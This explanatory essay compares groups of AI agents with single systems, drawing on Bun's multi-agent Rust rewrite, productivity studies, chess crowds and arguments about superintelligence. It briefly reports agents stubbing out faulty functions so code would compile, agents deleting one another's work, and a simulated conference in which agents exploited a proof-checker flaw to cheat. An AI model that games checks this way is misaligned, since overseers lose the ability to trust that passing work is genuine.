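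Over 11 days in May 2026, Sumner was the only engineer supervising about 50 workflows, each a repeated cycle of writing, reviewing and correcting. Up to four workflows ran at once, each with 16 copies of Claude, for a maximum of 64 agents.

The job could be split up because the old program already specified what each of its 1,448 files had to do, so an agent could translate one file without waiting for another. The old program also settled most of the unstated decisions that Yan worried about. Sumner and Claude settled many of the others in advance by writing a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Sumner then tried the process on three files before starting on the rest.

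The later stages were also easy to divide. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a working program, reported about 16,000 errors, and the workflow divided them among the agents. Bun's tests, which numbered more than 60,000 on one operating system, were written in a third language, so the same tests could check both versions. An agent could therefore find out whether a correction worked without asking another agent or waiting for a person's opinion.

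About two minutes after Sumner started the full translation, agents sharing files began setting aside and deleting one another's unfinished changes. He banned the commands responsible and split the agents among four copies of the files. When he later asked for code that would compile, some agents replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders. He changed the reviewers' instructions so that they would reject such workarounds.

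The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first translation took about two days. None of the code worked at that point, so most of the rewrite's 11 days went into making the pieces work together.

Two reviewing agents checked each change. Like Cognition's reviewer, they did not see the writer's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. They caught serious mistakes, such as code that would release the same memory twice. The finished translation passed every test but introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. The writers and reviewers were copies of one model, so they may have shared a blind spot, though people can miss such differences too.

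The project would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. This estimate compares the team of agents with people, not with a single agent.

Together, the agents generated 690 million tokens. A single agent writing 100 tokens per second would need 80 days to produce that many, not counting time spent reading files or waiting for tests. At 950 tokens per second, the speed Yan gives for one of Cognition's smaller models, it would need just over eight days. The team's clearest advantage was therefore speed, and a single agent that was fast and capable enough might have done the work alone.

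### More code than releases

Translating the code did not complete the project. Sumner merged the new version on 14 May, and some companies were using it by 8 July, but it was still available only as a preview. Projects with less thorough tests need even more human checking.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied what happens between writing software and releasing it. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

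| What developers produced | Amount compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks, because people still have to review changes and prepare releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other.

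A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, shows how strong that limit is. If *A* is the amount of code from AI and *H* is the human effort spent on it, both starting at 1, output is

(½*A*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3).

If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, multiplying it by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and no amount of code can raise output by more than 26%. Doubling both code and human effort doubles output. The human stages limit the gain from speeding up the rest, as the sequential steps do in Amdahl's law.

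The study covers AI coding tools in general, so it does not test whether several agents do better than one. But it suggests that adding agents to write code will achieve little where review is the bottleneck. Agents that review code could help more if people trust them enough to do less checking themselves.

Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so because they were about to start a busy project. To account for this, Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their earlier activity and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They could not measure software quality directly. In four large app marketplaces, total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown, either because the extra apps were poor or because people had not yet found them.

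### When a newer system takes the lead

Some combined systems have led public benchmarks. In February 2026, Johan Land's system led on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), the system produced candidate answers in several ways: by reasoning in text, writing code, using images and deliberating at length. A judging model then compared the full reasoning behind the candidates.

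These methods represent the puzzle differently, so they bring perspectives that copies with the same instructions might lack. Voting discards the evidence behind each answer, but a judge that reads the full reasoning can use it. This helps on these puzzles because several rules may fit the examples. If a square moves two places to the right and stops at the edge of the grid in every example, the rule could be "move two places" or "move to the edge". A judge that can see which rule each candidate used, and why, has more evidence for choosing between them than one that sees only the final grids.

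Newer systems later passed both Land's system and Google's AI co-mathematician, which had led on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. These results don't show that one agent is better than several, because a newer system may have a better underlying model and may also make several attempts in parallel before it answers. Scores are also hard to compare if the benchmark's problems have changed. A proper test would run the newer model both alone and inside the older combined system, on the same problems and with the same token budget.

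## Whether the advantage would survive against far more capable AI

AI far more capable than people does not exist yet, so nobody can test whether groups would keep any advantage over it. Any answer has to rest on argument, although studies of people and of current AI systems are relevant to some of the premises.

### The case for many models

Singer and Garzino Demo argue that deep breakthroughs will come from diverse groups of AI agents rather than one superintelligent model. They expect a diverse group to search more widely, because one agent's method may work where another's stalls. For example, Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data revealed constraints on the structure of DNA, and Watson and Crick used different theoretical tools to develop these into the double helix.

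They also expect a diverse group to avoid settling on one hypothesis too early, because its members start from different assumptions. Some members can also take risks while others are cautious. The *New York Times* once predicted that powered flight would take between one and ten million years. An AI trained on the evidence of the time might have agreed, but the engineering community could remain cautious as a whole while the Wright brothers tried anyway.

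These benefits require a variety of approaches, but they may not require several minds. Singer and Garzino Demo think it is exceptionally difficult for one investigator to be both reliable and adventurous. That may be true of people, who find it hard to spend years on an idea they expect to fail. An AI system could still spend a tenth of its budget testing a hypothesis it thought had a 5% chance of being right, as Kitcher's philosopher-monarch would. Singer and Garzino Demo also rely on Hong and Page's theorem, in which no single agent has all the group's methods.

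On their account, AI agents can differ by chance, by the perspective their instructions give them, or by constitution, meaning their training data and design. Copies of one model can differ in the first two ways. Its owner might tell one copy to analyse a social crisis as an economist and another as a political theorist. But if the model's training data omitted some chemical interaction, every copy will probably overlook it, including one told to criticise the others.

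The case for many models is therefore strongest when their constitutions differ. This fits Yang and colleagues' experiments, in which roles added almost nothing until the models differed too. Singer and Garzino Demo give the example of one model trained mainly on legal texts and another trained on biology. A single model trained on both could draw on both sets of facts, but it might not approach a problem as either specialist would. Models from rival companies may not differ in this way, since they often make the same mistakes.

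### A route through numbers

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, ask how AI might progress from the level of a typical person to superintelligence. To count as superintelligent, a system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a problem with the technology of 2010, and do it perhaps ten times faster. Coordinated groups of AI agents are one of four possible routes they discuss, along with larger models, new kinds of algorithm, and AI that improves AI.

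Combining AI systems into groups matters most if individual systems stop improving at about human level. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for more efficient software, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly growth of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from better algorithms to get 11.25, then round down. At that rate, a company that could run 1,000 human-level agents today could run a million in three years. These agents might form automated companies or trade in markets. A chief executive agent could talk to every employee directly, so an automated company would need fewer layers of management.

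Having more agents would not be enough for every task. By Amdahl's law, steps that must happen in sequence limit how much faster a million agents can finish than one. Genewein and colleagues think the main uncertainty is which tasks a large group can handle well.

Genewein and colleagues also call it an open research question how much more a group of near-identical language models can achieve than its members would separately. Human groups gain from specialising as well as from working in parallel, but AI groups today often gain only from working in parallel, because their "specialists" are the same general model with different instructions. Another question Genewein and colleagues leave open is whether a given amount of computation produces more intelligence when it runs many agents or one larger model. Their argument gives a reason to expect AI groups to outdo human organisations, but it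 does not show that AI groups would outdo a single AI system with equal resources.

Genewein and colleagues describe another difficulty, which they call the abstraction barrier. AI trained on human writing may be unable to go beyond human concepts, just as a model trained only on science from before Newton would be unlikely to arrive at general relativity. They suggest that a collective might reach superintelligence even if this barrier held back each member. More copies of a model could do more with the concepts they had, but they would all lack the same ones. Copies that ran experiments would have a better chance of finding the missing concepts than copies that only talked to one another.

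### Which coordination costs would disappear?

Singer and Garzino Demo expect AI groups to avoid most of the coordination problems that human groups have, partly because models do not irritate one another. But coordination can fail without any clash of personalities. Sumner's agents deleted one another's work, and Yan's managing agents wrongly treated their copies as having the same information they had. Better models may misunderstand one another less often, which could reduce these problems.

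Singer and Garzino Demo add that a detour that would take human researchers years may take an AI group only some computation. But this does not favour groups in particular, because a single system could also explore an unpromising idea for a while and then return to where it started.

Diversity also makes coordination harder, so the AI systems with the most to teach one another may have the most trouble doing it. Genewein and colleagues point out that identical systems can share what they learn directly, by averaging the adjustments that each one's experience would make to the model. Systems with different designs cannot simply average their adjustments, so they would have to explain what they had learned in words or some other common format.

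### One system with many lines of thought

The opposing case is that each advantage of a group makes up for a limit on its members, and a sufficiently capable AI might not have those limits. Current models can read several books in seconds. A far more capable model might hold all the evidence a team would gather, and Tran and Kiela's proof implies that it could then be at least as accurate as the team. It could pursue many lines of thought at once, or start over several times so that its first idea did not influence the rest. It could also argue with itself, as reasoning models already do in their notes.

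Such a system would still get stuck sometimes. Genewein and colleagues note that even a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, because there are too many possible games to search. It would have to use heuristics, which can fail. This supports Singer and Garzino Demo's premise that advanced models will pursue some approaches that look promising but fail.

A capable system does not necessarily need a second mind when one of its heuristics fails. It could switch to another, whereas Hong and Page's agents were limited to three step sizes each. It would need outside help only if it lacked a useful heuristic and could not invent one. Another model with different training might have that heuristic.

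### Kasparov against the World

A group could also have plenty of heuristics and still lose to one better thinker. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to vote on his opponent's moves. According to Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World*, about 50,000 people took part, each side had 24 hours per move, and the crowd resigned after 62 moves. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, a video about AI, compares the game to a team of reasonably good StarCraft players who share control of one army and lose to one very good player.

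The crowd came close to a draw, however. Kasparov said he often could not tell who was winning, even though he could read much of the crowd's discussion. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, criticise how the crowd chose its moves. Four young coaches made separate recommendations, and the move with the most votes won. Between 90% and 95% of voters saw only those recommendations, not the detailed analysis on the team's bulletin board. The ballot was also insecure, and one man showed he could cast 5% of the votes by himself.

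Marko and Haworth, who both contributed to the team, identify several mistakes near the end.

| Move | The crowd played | Better move | Who favoured the better move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | pawn to b5 | king to a1 | the team on the bulletin board |
| 52 | king to b2 | king to c1 | the team on the bulletin board |
| 54 | pawn to b4 | queen to d5 | analysts, after the game |
| 58 | queen to e4 | queen to f5 | one coach, whose advice arrived too late |

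Three of these mistakes support the complaint about aggregation, because somebody on the team had a better move and was outvoted. But the mistake that lost the game was at move 54, when a draw was probably still possible. Marko and Haworth credit the better move there to later analysis, so the team might not have found it under a different voting rule.

The crowd also owed much to one of its coaches, 15-year-old Irina Krush. She collected ideas from the bulletin board and stronger players, and published a tree of possible moves and replies. From move 10 to move 50, the crowd always played the move she recommended. Nielsen concludes that the crowd played better than any of its members could have. A reader who commented on his essay gives most of the credit to Krush and one grandmaster.

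The same reader puts Kasparov's rating 300 to 400 points above Krush's. Under the usual rating formula, a player who is *d* points weaker can expect this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

A player rated 350 points below an opponent is expected to score about 12%. Krush would therefore have been unlikely to do as well alone in an ordinary game. But a day per move gives weaker players time to check their ideas, and both sides used computers, so the game does not cleanly measure what the crowd added.

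Later crowds had mixed results. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat nearly 70,000 people in 2024, and Magnus Carlsen drew with more than 143,000 in 2025 (AP, *Chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen forced into a draw*). Carlsen's opponents cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves (Morse 2025, *Magnus Carlsen held to draw by 143,000 opponents*), or about 16,000 per move, so only about one in nine of those who signed up voted on a typical move. Chess programs had also improved greatly since 1999 (*Before Vishy Vs. The World, There Was Kasparov Vs. The World*), so any voters who consulted one could have strengthened the crowd.

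These games suggest that a well-organised group can make up for a modest difference in skill, but they provide little evidence about a large one. The best chess programs are now much further ahead of Carlsen than he is of other grandmasters, and adding more voters would not close that gap unless some of them used chess programs too.

### Are corporations superintelligent?

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* extends this argument to business. The view that corporations are not superintelligences is usually associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The article's example is a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010. The company could let its best player choose the moves, but its other employees would add little, and it would lose to the world champion.

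Arbital's *Are corporations superintelligent* accepts that companies far surpass individuals at work that people can do in parallel. Boeing, for example, can design a much better airliner than one of its engineers could. The article adds that the work has to split into "human-sized pieces". Hiring more people does not solve a problem that requires somebody to understand more at once than any person can, and it does not let a company think faster than its employees.

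Another part of the argument concerns a standard called instrumental efficiency. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* explains it with a chess program so strong that you could never spot a mistake in its play. If a move looks bad to you, you should conclude that you have missed something. Companies do not meet this standard, because outsiders can often see a better strategy than the company's own. According to a comment on the AI Impacts article, a company's share price commonly rises as soon as it dismisses its chief executive.

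This standard is much stricter than outdoing the best member. Suppose a company makes 100 decisions and gets 80 right, while each of its 1,000 employees would have got 70 right. For most of the 20 mistakes, some employee would probably have made the right decision, but none would have done better overall. A reply to the comment argues that efficiency is relative, so an institution may be efficient compared with one observer but not with a market.

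Arbital's argument is more persuasive about groups of people than about groups in general. It expects a superintelligence's advantages over a company to include a larger brain with fast internal connections and "perfectly cooperative and coordinated copies of itself". The larger brain favours a single intelligence, but the copies do so only if they count as one intelligence rather than as a group.

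### Counting a thousand copies

A person has one brain, one memory and roughly one set of goals, so counting any of these gives the same number of minds. With AI, the number depends on which of them is counted. Genewein and colleagues note that an AI system's owner can copy its memory as well as its program, and they allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run a copy of the same model to look for the cause of a new illness. An observer could count minds by the copies' weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds), by their memories or by their goals. The table shows which of the claimed advantages several minds would still have over one.

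| Claimed advantage | Counting weights: the copies are one mind | Counting memories: the copies are 1,000 minds | Counting goals: the copies are one mind if they share a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| More evidence | no | yes, until they pool it | no |
| More varied experience | yes, from different training | only from what happens after copying | no |
| More ideas | yes, if different training produces them | yes, from chance and new evidence | no |
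| Finer division of labour | no | yes for speed, no for skill | no |

If each set of weights counts as one mind, then copies of a model that observe patients in 1,000 hospitals and divide the work among themselves are a single mind. A second mind would have to be a different model, which might recognise a cause that the first had never learned about. The main advantage that remains for a group of minds is therefore varied experience, along with the ideas it produces.

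Counting minds by memory matches the definition of a single intelligence used here. The copies start as one mind because they have the same memories. By evening they have seen different patients and become 1,000 minds. Together they have more evidence than any one copy, and they finish sooner than one copy working through every hospital in turn. But they had the same training, so they may all miss the same cause.

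If the copies pooled everything and could use it all, they would become one mind again, but that could take a lot of reading. If each of a thousand copies wrote 5,000 tokens of notes a day, they would produce five million tokens, and the copies would have to read about five billion in total for each to see all the others' notes. One central copy would have to read only the five million, but that is 25 times the 200,000-token limit in Anthropic's research system. Averaging what the copies learn, as Genewein and colleagues describe, would avoid the reading but might lose a detail seen at only one hospital.

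Counting minds by their goals gives the least support to the argument for many minds. By this count, a team of very different models with a shared goal is one mind, yet it can have all four advantages. If each hospital told its copy to protect the hospital's reputation, the 1,000 copies would count as separate minds despite having identical weights. Their conflicting goals would add no evidence or skill, and might lead them to hide cases from one another.

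Agents given the same task may still pursue it differently. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which one agent found a fault in the proof-checking software and used it to cheat. Many others copied the trick, but some warned their peers, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. By the end, the agents had at least two distinct goals, so the group would count as at least two minds if minds are counted by their goals.

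### Limits that intelligence may not remove

Some limits that make groups useful would probably weaken as AI improved. One is limited attention. A system that could use every part of a long file equally well would not need others to read parts of it. Another is the time needed to learn, which forced the inventors Jones studied to find partners. An AI system that learned quickly enough could master every subject itself.

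Other limits depend less on intelligence. A camera in Oslo cannot film a street in Lima, however clever the system behind it. One system can have cameras in both cities, but the pictures take time to reach it because no signal travels faster than light. A radio message takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, so a rover sliding towards a crater cannot wait for instructions. Something on Mars has to decide what to do, using evidence nobody on Earth has seen yet.

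Genewein and colleagues also point out that the physical world runs in real time. Faster thinking will not shorten a medical trial that has to follow patients for five years. Ten such trials would take 50 years one after another, but five years if run at once. The parallel trials would need many clinics, but one system could plan them all and read all the results.

Private information may keep agents separate for longer. Hayek thought that much useful knowledge stays with the people on the spot. A far more capable AI might work out much of what they leave unsaid, but it could not deduce a randomly chosen secret code. Hospitals might also refuse to let patients' records leave the building but allow an AI system inside to read them. Each hospital would then need an agent with its own memory, though all the agents could use the same model. If the hospitals later agreed to release the records,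 one system could read them all.
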